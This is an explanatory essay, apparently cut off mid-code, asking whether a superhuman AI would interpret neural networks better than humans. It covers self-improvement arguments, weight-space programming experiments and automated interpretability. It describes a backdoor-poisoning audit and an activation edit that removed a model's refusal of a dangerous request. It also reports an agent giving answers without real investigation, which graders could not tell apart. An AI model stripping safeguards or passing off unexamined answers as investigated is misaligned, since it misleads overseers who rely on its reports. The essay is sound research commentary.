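# Would a superhuman AI find neural networks easier or harder to understand than humans do?

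## What the question asks, and why it is asked

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through long chains of arithmetic on stored numbers. The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks with billions of these numbers. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs score well. The people who run the procedure can read every number in the resulting system, but they have almost no account of how it works. Researchers have tried for well over a decade to work out what the numbers compute, with modest success. It is an open question whether an AI far more capable than humans would find this work easier or harder than they do, and the question matters most in arguments about AI systems that build other AI systems.

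### The dispute over self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Most later accounts of the danger assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater capability helps with nearly any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disagrees. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI about to build a more capable successor stands where humans stand when they build AI. (He talks of an AI's goals and fears, but only as shorthand for how such a system would act.) His argument runs roughly like this:

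1. Any level of capability can go with any goal, so a more capable system does not come with the right goals attached.
2. Staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost every goal, so a capable system with different goals becomes a rival to its maker.
3. Alignment, which means getting a new system to pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard.
4. None of this depends on the maker being human.

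An AI seems to have one solution that humans lack. It could copy its objective function, the formula that scored it during training, into its successor. Salib replies that training does not reliably produce a system that pursues what the formula rewards. In an experiment he cites, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When the researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, though half of them were useless. It had learned to pursue keys, even though the formula rewarded only opening chests.

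If an AI's real goals are learned in this way, they are scattered across billions of numbers in its network, and it has to find them before it can pass them on. Salib concludes that the AI could bind a successor to its goals only if it could first fully interpret them, which is also one of the main things humans cannot do. He therefore expects AIs of roughly human ability to put off improving themselves until they have solved alignment.

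Salib acknowledges a large exception to his argument, which is that an AI that had solved alignment could improve itself without this risk. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, where he writes as petersalib, he doubts that an AI could foresee a shift in its own values "unless the AI had solved interpretability" and could monitor the relevant numbers. He also limits the parity between humans and AIs to AIs of about human ability, and expects superhuman ones to solve alignment before humans do. The paper therefore supports "harder" less strongly than its title suggests. It shows what an AI would lack if it could not read networks, but gives no reason to think that a much more capable AI would still be unable to read them. Some improvements also hardly require reading networks. Salib grants that faster hardware carries less risk, though he thinks most of the changes that would transform an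 AI's abilities are riskier.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, takes a more hopeful view of what AI could do here. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. Such an institution would have to check its AI systems repeatedly for loyalty, including any new systems meant to replace the old ones, partly by looking inside them. They point to a team at OpenAI that, with a lot of work, came to understand a small part of one network in great detail. No human team could put that much work into every part of a large network, but many copies of an AGI perhaps could.

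They estimate that a high degree of transparency is more likely than not, provided that the institution selects its systems partly for being interpretable and spends heavily on analysing them. They also say that future systems may by default be more complex and so harder to analyse. The AI copies in their argument are about as capable as a human. They understand each component as well as a human would, but they can get through all the components. The argument therefore doesn't claim that AI would understand networks better than people do, and it doesn't consider a superhuman interpreter.

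Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be catastrophic, take a position between the two. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that present AIs understand the numbers inside themselves no better than people understand their own neurons. They expect this to change, because a later AI might become able to understand and edit its own numbers, or might work out how to build a more comprehensible kind of AI without having to decipher the old kind. They do not claim that it would be better than humans at reading any given network. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper about agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares a human building an AI with an AI building a more intelligent successor, and judges the problem hard for both. One reason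 it gives is that either builder may not fully understand itself and its own goals.

For decades nobody had to settle this question. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes how, by November 2026, companies were openly pursuing recursive self-improvement. Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, tried a simple test that an ordinary user could run. He asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, and it did so from a single prompt. The model was poor, as expected with so little computing power. Conitzer worries about a later stage, when people still approve each step but no longer follow what is going on, and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. How far people can trust that argument depends partly on whether the AI can tell what its successor will do.

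### What is inside a trained network

A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights (or parameters), which stay fixed afterwards, while the network computes new activations for each input. A neuron is a small unit in this computation. It takes activations from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as changing a negative total to zero. With weights of 2 and −1 and incoming activations of 3 and 4, the total is 6 − 4 = 2, so the neuron passes on 2. With incoming activations of 1 and 4, the total is −2, so it passes on 0. Large networks have many layers, with thousands of neurons in each.

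Anyone who has the file containing a neural network's weights can inspect every step of its computation. This white-box access means that they can read, run, alter and copy the weights and record all the activations, as well as see the outputs. But the file doesn't explain what any number is for. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said exactly what each number in the program meant and, with some confidence, how changing it would alter the play, because they had put each one there for a purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Explaining it in terms of quantum fields would be accurate but useless to anyone who wanted to know how the gears fit together. In much the same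 way, a list of weights describes a network accurately but doesn't explain how it works.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents ("this text is in French", "this number is a date"), and for circuits, which are connected sets of parts that compute something from those features. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no obvious connection. This makes a network harder to understand than it would be if each neuron represented one feature.

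The usual explanation is a hypothesis called superposition. A network with a thousand neurons may store several thousand features, each as a pattern across many neurons, so every neuron is part of many patterns. This works as long as only a few features are present at a time, because the patterns then rarely interfere with one another.

### Four standards of understanding

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition is sensible, but it covers tasks of very different difficulty. Even in a small case, an interpreter (the person or AI trying to understand the network) may succeed at one and fail at another.

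Around the end of 2024, many language models said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9 when asked to compare them. Yudkowsky and Soares recount a demonstration of this error by Transluce, an independent research lab, on a fairly small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. The lab had recorded which texts most strongly activated each place in the network and had trained a second AI to summarise the results in English. When the model gave its wrong answer, some of the most active places had summaries about the attacks of 11 September, dates in general, or Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 if both are read as dates or as chapter and verse. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

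The weakest standard is naming, which means saying what a part of the network responds to, as the English summaries do. An accurate name can still leave out most of the part's role, because the part may also respond to things missing from the summary, and the name doesn't cover what the rest of the network does with the signal.

A good explanation should also predict how the model answers other questions. If the model treats the numbers as dates or verses, it should also go wrong on 4.8 and 4.12, where the order of days differs from the order of decimals, and it should get 4.2 and 4.7 right. It should do better on 9.9 and 9.850, since no month has 850 days and no chapter of the Bible has 850 verses. If it called 9.850 bigger, another explanation would start to look more plausible, such as that it treats the numbers as software versions (version 9.850 comes after version 9.9). As Yudkowsky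 and Soares describe it, the demonstration concerns a single question, so it doesn't test these predictions.

Editing means changing the network in a way that has the intended effect and no other effects that matter. Transluce's edit had the intended effect, but if it fixed the arithmetic while making the model's answers about calendar dates worse, it would not meet this standard. An edit can also work when the editor understands little about the network, just as someone can stop a car alarm by pulling fuses until the noise ends. The order from weak to strong is therefore only approximate, because fixing one answer may be easier than predicting a hundred.

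The strongest standard is a guarantee that some behaviour never occurs, in this case that the model never misorders two decimals. The 10,000 numbers from 0.00 to 99.99 make about 50 million pairs, and a computer could try them all in one fixed wording. That would give a limited guarantee without any understanding of the model. But the question can come in any phrasing and after any preceding text, and nobody can test every combination. For untested inputs, the guarantee has to come from an argument about the mechanism. It also lapses when the network changes. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that when systems revise the process by which they improve, guarantees for one version need checking again for the next, and that how they would hold up over long sequences of revisions remains an open question.

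Some of the disagreement about self-improvement is about which of these standards an AI would need to meet. In Salib's account, the AI must *fully* interpret its own goals before it can pass them on, which at least approaches a guarantee. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that only needs systems whose goals are similar enough to its own, and that supplements what its interpreters can learn with behavioural tests, frequent resets and constant supervision. An AI could well learn enough about a successor to make relying on it a reasonable risk, while remaining far from a proof that it shares the AI's goals.

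### Two comparisons

The question doesn't specify which network the human and the AI are each trying to understand (the subject network). In the same-network comparison, a human and an AI study the same subject network with the same white-box access, and the question is which of them understands it better or sooner. In the own-level comparison, the AI studies a network about as capable as itself, and the question is whether it finds this easier or harder than humans find understanding today's networks.

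The answers can differ, as two lines of invented figures show:

- Today's network takes a human team a year to explain, and takes the AI a day.
- A network as capable as the AI takes the AI ten years.

The AI's task is 365 times easier than the humans' in the first comparison and ten times harder in the second, because the second network takes the AI 3,650 times as much work as the first. In general, if the AI is *M* times as good an interpreter as the humans, and a network at its own level is *N* times as hard to interpret as today's, then interpreting that network is *N*/*M* times as hard for the AI as interpreting today's networks is for humans. Evidence that AI systems are fast or skilled at interpretability helps estimate *M* but not *N*. The formula is crude because it treats skill as a single number, and an interpreter that lacks a necessary idea may make no progress however long it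 works. *N* and *M* may also have different values for naming than for guarantees.

People who want an AI's help with the networks they have now care about the same-network comparison. Salib's AI faces the own-level comparison when it looks for its own goals, and is in a worse position when it studies a more capable successor. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* has the unusual option of no longer improving its AI technology at all, in which case *N* would stop growing while its interpreters kept working. A company racing to build the next model would have to stop racing to do the same.

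Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about weights and neurons uses another baseline. It compares an AI reading itself with humans reading their own brains. Humans have white-box access to neural networks, as the AI would, but they have nothing like it to brains.

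## Equal access to the weights

An AI is itself a neural network, so it may seem better placed than a person to read one. But people have the numbers too, and a short argument starts from that fact:

1. Researchers who hold a network's file can already read, run, alter and copy every weight in it.
2. They still understand little of what large networks compute.
3. So access is not what they lack.
4. An AI with the same file gets no further access.
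5. So if the AI understands the network better, its advantage must come from something else, such as speed, the number of copies at work, or better ideas.

The argument rules out only one reason for expecting an AI to understand neural networks better than people do, which is that it could open its own weights file and see how it works. An AI might still do better for other reasons.

The second premise is compatible with some progress. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that researchers have helped explain how language models represent concepts and carry out certain simple tasks. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) notes that a network's weights and architecture (the plan of how its units connect) fully determine its output for every possible input, and asks why not simply train a second network to turn weights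 into interpretations. People have tried, but much of that work recovers simpler facts, such as the training settings or how well the network scores on a test.

### Brains, a chip and a worm

The table compares white-box access to a network with what neuroscientists can do to a living brain:

| | Trained network | Living brain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the connections | The file gives the exact strength of each one | Nobody can measure them all |
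| Recording activity | Every activation, for any input | A small and noisy sample of the neurons |
| Repeating a run | The same input can give the same activations again | The brain has changed since the last trial |
| Altering a part | Any weight can change and change back | Damage is often permanent, and stimulation is imprecise |
| Copying | As many identical copies as the computers can hold | None |

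If access were the main obstacle, a neuroscientist with everything in the middle column should make rapid progress. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested a version of this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple and Atari machines. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and rebuilt its roughly 3,500 transistors as a simulation, so Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring and could record every transistor at every moment. They treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

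They began by removing transistors one at a time, much as neurologists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. A smaller group mattered to only one or two games. Each transistor does a small piece of general work, such as part of an addition, which one game happens to depend on when another does not. A careless analyst might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

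Other methods gave similar results. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings. A method that looks for patterns shared by many transistors did pick out the clock signal, which synchronizes the chip's parts, and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed that the chip fetches instructions one at a time, holds numbers in registers and passes them through an arithmetic unit, which is what a student learns about such a chip.

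The chip is a good test because people already know how it works. The result supports the claim that complete access is not enough for understanding. But the chip can be understood, since engineers designed it and others can follow the design. The methods lacked concepts like "register" and "instruction". The study also made limited use of the available access. Jonas and Kording observed the chip running three whole games, whereas an engineer would probably have run tiny test programs that differed by one instruction. And since people designed the chip in orderly layers, it may be easier to understand than a trained network of the same size, once someone has the right concepts.

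People often cite the roundworm *C. elegans* as a second case. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons in 1986, and forty years later they still cannot derive the worm's behaviour from it. This shows only that partial access is not enough, because the diagram is like a network's architecture without the weights. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, or whether one neuron excites or quiets the next.

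### The optimists' reply

People have long complained that a trained network is only a wall of numbers. *Reading Made-Up Minds* traces this complaint from the epilogue Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote for their book *Perceptrons* in 1988 to Yudkowsky's phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" (networks store their weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers). Some people conclude that we should build AI out of something easier to read.

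*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that probably no other kind of generally intelligent system would be easier to understand than today's neural networks. Animals became clever by growing more neurons, and large networks of simple, uniform units overtook decades of hand-designed AI within a few years. The essay's conclusion is that general intelligence probably has to come from such networks, and that the ones people now build are the easiest to inspect. They compute in step, one layer after another, whereas the neurons in a brain fire at their own times. Their weights are also stored in a digital file, while reading the strength of one connection in an artificial brain made of physical parts could take a lot of work.

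The essay then attributes the difficulty to the subject matter rather than to the matrices. A model that predicts all kinds of human writing has to represent much of what people write about, and any other system that predicted text equally well would also be hard to understand at first.

This is a persuasive case against the hope of an easy alternative, but "the easiest of the kinds we know" is weak praise, and the essay concedes that its thesis makes no network easier to understand. It also agrees with the equal-access argument more than its title suggests. It closes with an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions and despairs of understanding them. Johannes Kepler found his laws in those same tables. Others had the tables and failed, while Kepler succeeded through the idea of an ellipse and years of calculation. A superhuman AI might succeed with networks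 in the same way, through its ideas and patience, while working from the same weights as everyone else.

### Language models that read weights as text

All this assumes that an AI with the same file as a person has the same access in practice. In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported results that seemed to cast doubt on this. Takehi and colleagues pasted the weights of small networks as plain text into the prompt of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. From 17,253 numbers, with no tools, Astra named the game that a network had learned to play, with 99% confidence in the case of Breakout. Takehi and colleagues call this reading weights "natively" and say that it goes well beyond what they would expect from humans or conventional algorithms.

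If Astra takes in a matrix the way a person takes in a sentence, then there is a real difference between them even though both have the same file. Strictly, this would be a difference in ability, not access, so the argument would still hold, but its conclusion would seem much less deflating.

Honnibal (2026) complained the next day, in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, that the experiments vary a good deal in what Astra could use. The table combines his summary with details from two later studies, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026).

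| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | Weights as text | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Weights as text | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair a network that leaves a simulated car stuck | 172,000 | Weights as text | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | 20,486 | The game's rules and code | 517 points, against 25 for a trained network |
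| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Up to 50 runs of the network | A network that plays |
| Name a small text model's language and find the parts that copy earlier text | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 right |
| Stop a language model from getting stuck in loops | 0.8 billion | Python and up to 50 rounds of runs | Maths score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The last of these, which attracted the most attention, involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, 85 of the model's first 96 trial answers to maths problems ran on until they hit the length limit. Astra traced the repetition to a signal that two of the network's layers kept adding, and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Afterwards, only a third of the maths answers hit the limit, down from 93%.

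When Astra tried to improve the maths of Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Astra could remove an obstacle to a skill the network already had, but it could not add a skill the network lacked. Ahmed also recounts that Astra could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to tell users what they want to hear, but could tell once it had access to attention patterns, which record which earlier words a model draws on as it processes a text. Since the kind of access affects what the same interpreter can find, the equal-access argument needs both sides to be able to run the network as well as read its weights.

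Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that Takehi and colleagues released complete logs, and that some of their results cover thousands of trials while others are based on three or four correct answers. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, spent three days repeating the main experiments. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts, and both did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix. So the models do get their answers from the weights, but this doesn't show what information they extract.

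### What the models get from the weights

The game networks take a 10-by-10 board as input, and the prompt labels what each group of inputs represents, such as the player or the obstacles, so each weight in the first layer corresponds to a known square and kind of object. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) uses three lines of Python to add up the size of the weights for each square and plots the result as a heatmap. Breakout's paddle appears as a row along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze is easy to recognise. Astra manages this without a calculator, which is impressive, but a person with a laptop can see the same thing at a glance.

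Goworek and colleagues then tested whether Astra could find anything that the heatmap doesn't show. They trained networks on three games outside the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it with the "do nothing" action. In all three attempts Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but it wrongly concluded that the player caught a mole by stepping on it. In another game the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while the ship fires at it. Astra worked out that the player had to move down past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row, but not that the target was firing them. It did best on a shooting game. In one of three attempts, it inferred that "up" and "down" must fire shots, because those actions had strong weights even though the player never left its row.

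Astra does well here by the earlier standard for naming, since it usually identifies where things are on the board, but it often fails to predict what the player's actions will do.

Ahmed tested Claude Opus 5.5 without the helpful labels, on image networks of about 125,000 weights. The model was good at what he calls local arithmetic, such as working out that one network had stopped training after about three updates, but it seemed to fill in the meaning from memory. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a famous collection of small photographs in ten classes, it correctly named the collection and grouped the four vehicle outputs together. When Ahmed moved the vehicles to other output positions, it found the group again but named the outputs as if they were still in the standard order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images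 with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. These were mostly single runs with one model, so they show what kinds of errors it made more than how often it makes them.

Current models can read a network extremely well when it is in effect a program stored as weights. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to turn the Breakout network that Astra had written back into ordinary code. The models could use Python to analyse the weights but could not run the network. Astra took about four minutes and Opus about six, and both programs correctly predicted the network's move in all 49,189 game states tested. But only 815 of this network's 20,486 weights are not zero, and its important units work as on/off switches, whereas a trained network of the same kind uses nearly all of its weights and has mechanisms spread across them. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write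 a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no short program behind it, its attempts averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network.

Still, few people could work out even a tidy network in four minutes. This speed advantage is consistent with the equal-access argument, and people who want an AI's help may care more about the speed than about where it comes from.

### From small networks to frontier models

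A person reading one weight a second could read a 17,253-weight network in under five hours. Reading the roughly 800 million weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B would take about 25 years without sleep. An AI reads text much faster, but it can hold only a limited amount at once. Language models take in text as tokens, which are short fragments such as a few digits. If a weight takes five tokens, a model that can hold a million tokens has room for 200,000 weights, or about 1/4,000 of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

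So the AI, like people, has to write programs that reduce the matrices to something short enough to read. In the table of experiments, every network that Astra read purely as text has fewer than 200,000 weights, and Astra needed Python for the two language models. The human and the AI are then both reading summaries, and success depends on knowing which summaries to compute. Goworek and colleagues report that Astra found the copying parts of the 7.2-million-weight model by multiplying certain weight matrices together, a method that human researchers had published and that the prompt did not mention. Fazl Barez, a researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times, in *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had trained on earlier experiments led by humans. If he is right, Astra's ideas about networks have so far come from the people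 it is being compared with.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a set of 42 tasks, gives a rough picture of how this changes with the task. It was built partly because an AI that can run a network as often as it likes can find a good edit by trial and error, without understanding the network. The benchmark therefore meters every run and allows none in the reading tasks. On those tasks, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. Repairs were harder, and no model came close to the fixes that ordinary training could find for language models. The Claude models did no better than guessing at whether a requested edit was possible. That judgement depends on whether a network lacks a skill or has it but cannot use it, and a safety inspector would want to know something similar about a dangerous skill.

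Larger edits are also possible. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) finds that, in models of up to 7 billion weights, edits by frontier models can match fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). The frontier models relied partly on what they already knew about the task. The paper concludes that the method "adds legibility, not accuracy", since people can see what an edit does more easily than what fine-tuning does.

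Auditing is the use that matters most for safety. To test it, Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights each and poisoned one of each pair so that a particular keyword would make it produce gibberish. Astra could open the weight files as text but could not run code. It picked out the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts when the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it had come at the end, which is hardly better than guessing. It never found the keyword or described the gibberish. In the 10 attempts where the poison was present throughout, Astra noticed that some rare tokens had trained values in one model and still had their starting values in the other. This difference did help it identify the poisoned model, but it wrongly took those tokens for the trigger.

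No AI in the November experiments read a network close to its own size. Kimi K3, a large model with public weights, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the software developer Willison (2026). That is about 160 million times as many as the game networks have, and 3,500 times as many as the Qwen model that Astra repaired. Willison also got a much smaller model than Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 27B, to repeat one of the game readings on his laptop.

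I therefore give little credence to the idea that AI systems have special access to other networks. They have shown that they can do known kinds of analysis quickly, and sometimes without tools. This could change, since Goworek and colleagues found that models from late 2025 could barely read weights, while those from July 2026 read them well. But even a later model that could read large networks at sight would still be working from the same weights that people have.

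### An AI without its own file

An AI can have less access to its own weights than its developers, who have full white-box access. When a company runs a model for its customers, the computers use the weights to calculate every word, but the weights are not in the text the model receives. Unless someone gives the model the file or it obtains a copy, it can study itself only through its own behaviour.

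Most people outside the company also lack this access. Goworek and colleagues could not inspect Astra's internals to see how it reads weights, or find out how OpenAI had trained it. To guess whether it was a new network or an older one with more training, they sent it twelve short texts and compared the token counts with those of its predecessors. The counts matched, which is consistent with further training of an older network but doesn't prove it.

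An AI agent running on someone's laptop from a model with public weights could in principle open the file that contains its weights. For a private model, the equal-access argument holds only if the developers choose to share the weights with it, which they might well do if they wanted its help with interpretability.

Salib's AI has to find its own goals before it can pass them on. For that it would need its own weights, and preferably also the training data and earlier versions of the network, which developers keep and can compare with the current one. Astra's 10 correct answers in the poisoning test depended on having a clean model to compare with the poisoned one. An AI with only its current weights could not make that kind of comparison.

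## How far speed, copies and experiments help

An AI with the same file as everyone else can still work faster than a human researcher. A company can also run thousands of copies of it at once, and each copy can experiment on the network day and night. How much this helps depends on the kind of work, and interpreting a network takes at least four kinds:

- labelling, or saying what a single part responds to
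- tracing how the parts combine to produce a behaviour
- inventing the methods and concepts that labelling and tracing rely on
- checking whether an explanation is right

Copies of an AI can divide the work of labelling neurons almost perfectly, because each copy can label a neuron without waiting for the others. Tracing connections is harder to divide. Copies can examine different connections at the same time, but a copy often can't understand what a later part of the network does until it knows what the earlier parts send it.

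Invention is the hardest work to divide among copies. Researchers noticed polysemantic neurons, proposed superposition as the explanation, and only then had a reason to build tools that try to undo it. A thousand copies could have explored a thousand guesses at each stage, but they would still have had to go through the stages in order. Faster thinking would shorten only the parts that consist of thinking. If the next step depends on training a new network for three weeks, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster still waits three weeks, unless it finds a way to do without the training.

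Copies help more with some parts of checking an explanation than with others. Ten thousand copies can test a prediction on ten thousand inputs at once, but working out which test would expose a wrong explanation is closer to inventing a new idea.

### Neurons, pairs and Amdahl's law

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. If a person needed ten minutes to label each neuron, the whole network would take 51,200 hours, or about 26 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. That is a large but plausible project. Ten thousand copies of an AI, each working at human speed, would finish in a little over five hours.

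Labels leave out how the neurons work together. The 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs. Studying each pair for one minute would take roughly 790 million hours, or 390,000 person-years of full-time work. The ten thousand copies would need nine years of continuous work, or about 33 days if each also worked 100 times faster than a person. Some mechanisms involve three neurons, and the same fast copies would need more than 9,000 years to do the equivalent of one minute of human work on every group of three.

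Nobody would do the work this way, because most pairs have no interaction worth explaining and a program can measure the strength of many connections in seconds. But the interpreter needs a rule for which pairs to skip. If a rule safely discarded all but one pair in a million, one person could examine the remaining 47,000 in about five months. So one person with a good enough method would get more done than ten thousand copies without it.

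Speeding up part of a job also has a limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole job runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Take a project of 1,000 days in which 90% of the work runs 10,000 times faster. Those 900 days shrink to about two hours, but the other 100 days remain, so the project runs just under 10 times faster. If 99% of the work speeds up, ten slow days remain and the project runs about 99 times faster. Raising the 10,000 to a million would change almost nothing in either case. What matters is how much of the work stays slow.

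No one seems to have measured that share for interpretability. It may include human review, training runs and problems that nobody yet knows how to approach. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that human experts review a random sample, for example 5%, of the explanations that AI systems produce. For GPT-2 XL, this would mean 15,360 labels. If reviewing a label takes as long as writing one, the review would take people 2,560 hours, so the AI could reduce the original 51,200 hours by a factor of 20 at most.

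Amdahl's law assumes that the slow share of the work is fixed, but an AI might be able to shrink that share. For instance, it could replace one slow human judgement with a million quick tests, if it knew which tests to run.

### What AI interpreters do now

Much automated labelling begins with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations in one layer of the subject network as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. If the superposition hypothesis is right, these patterns should be closer to single features than neurons are. The list often has tens of thousands of patterns, too many for people to label, so a language model labels each one from the texts that activate it most strongly, as in Transluce's demonstration.

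These first labels are often too broad. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system to sharpen them using agents, which are language models that can use tools and decide what to do next from the results. One agent searches for patterns related to a topic the user names. Another takes a pattern's first label and writes 12 texts that should activate the pattern and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the network and revises the label where its predictions failed. In Google's Gemma 2, for example, one pattern's first label was about technology and troubleshooting. The texts that activated it turned out to be in informal French, and every revised label mentioned this.

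After up to four rounds, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked the first label and the revised ones on seven measures. A revised label ranked highest for 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's language model, 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 64% of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini.

If the ranking contains one original label and four revisions, a revision will come top 80% of the time even when all five are equally good. The results for Gemini and Claude are therefore about what chance would produce. GPT-4o mini's first label won 37% of the time, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance. A language model also supplied four of the seven measures. The revisions may well help in particular cases, as with the French, but these win rates don't show that they help in general.

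Other results support the system better. In a network trained so that most of its weights were zero, it found neurons that other researchers had picked out by hand. It also found a pattern related to explosives in a version of Gemma. When the researchers subtracted this pattern from the activations, the model stopped refusing a dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated one and answered harmless questions normally. They report this successful edit for only one dangerous prompt.

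Explaining a circuit is harder than labelling a feature, partly because researchers seldom know the right answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 84 small networks whose circuits people designed. Someone writes a short program, and a compiler turns it into the weights of a network. Further training then makes the weights look more like ordinary ones while keeping each step of the program in its place. The 84 circuits have 163 parts in total. Khan and colleagues told the language model agents which parts mattered, and the agents had to work out what each one did.

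One of these networks reads a row of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that were "x". An early part flags each "x", and a later part averages the flags. An agent that suspects this can test the early part by patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. It gives an "x" the activations of another letter, and vice versa. If the fraction changes as it would if the letters themselves were swapped, the agent keeps its guess. Otherwise, it makes a new guess, up to three times for each part.

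| Language model | Role of the part | Description of the part (0–1) | Task of the whole network | Test code that ran | Soundness of test plans (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because the agents chose from five roles and always choosing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions of what each part does in this network were much weaker.

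Khan and colleagues also examined the agents' mistakes in a sample of 17 parts. The three stronger models' guesses almost always fitted what the agents had observed, but problems arose when the agents tested those guesses. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, though nearly half its code failed to run, while Claude's code nearly always ran but many of its tests covered only part of the claim. Newer models will probably write code that fails less often, so some of these problems should be temporary.

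Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, without prescribing any steps. It altered the network's activations to test its explanation in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network running, and in 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. Yet it named the task correctly about 77% of the time, the same rate as with the full procedure. This is worrying because someone who graded only those answers could not have told which ones came from an investigation.

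### When looking inside adds nothing

AI agents can also investigate a network without opening it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd answers that language models gave to prompts, most of them from real users. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
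}
```

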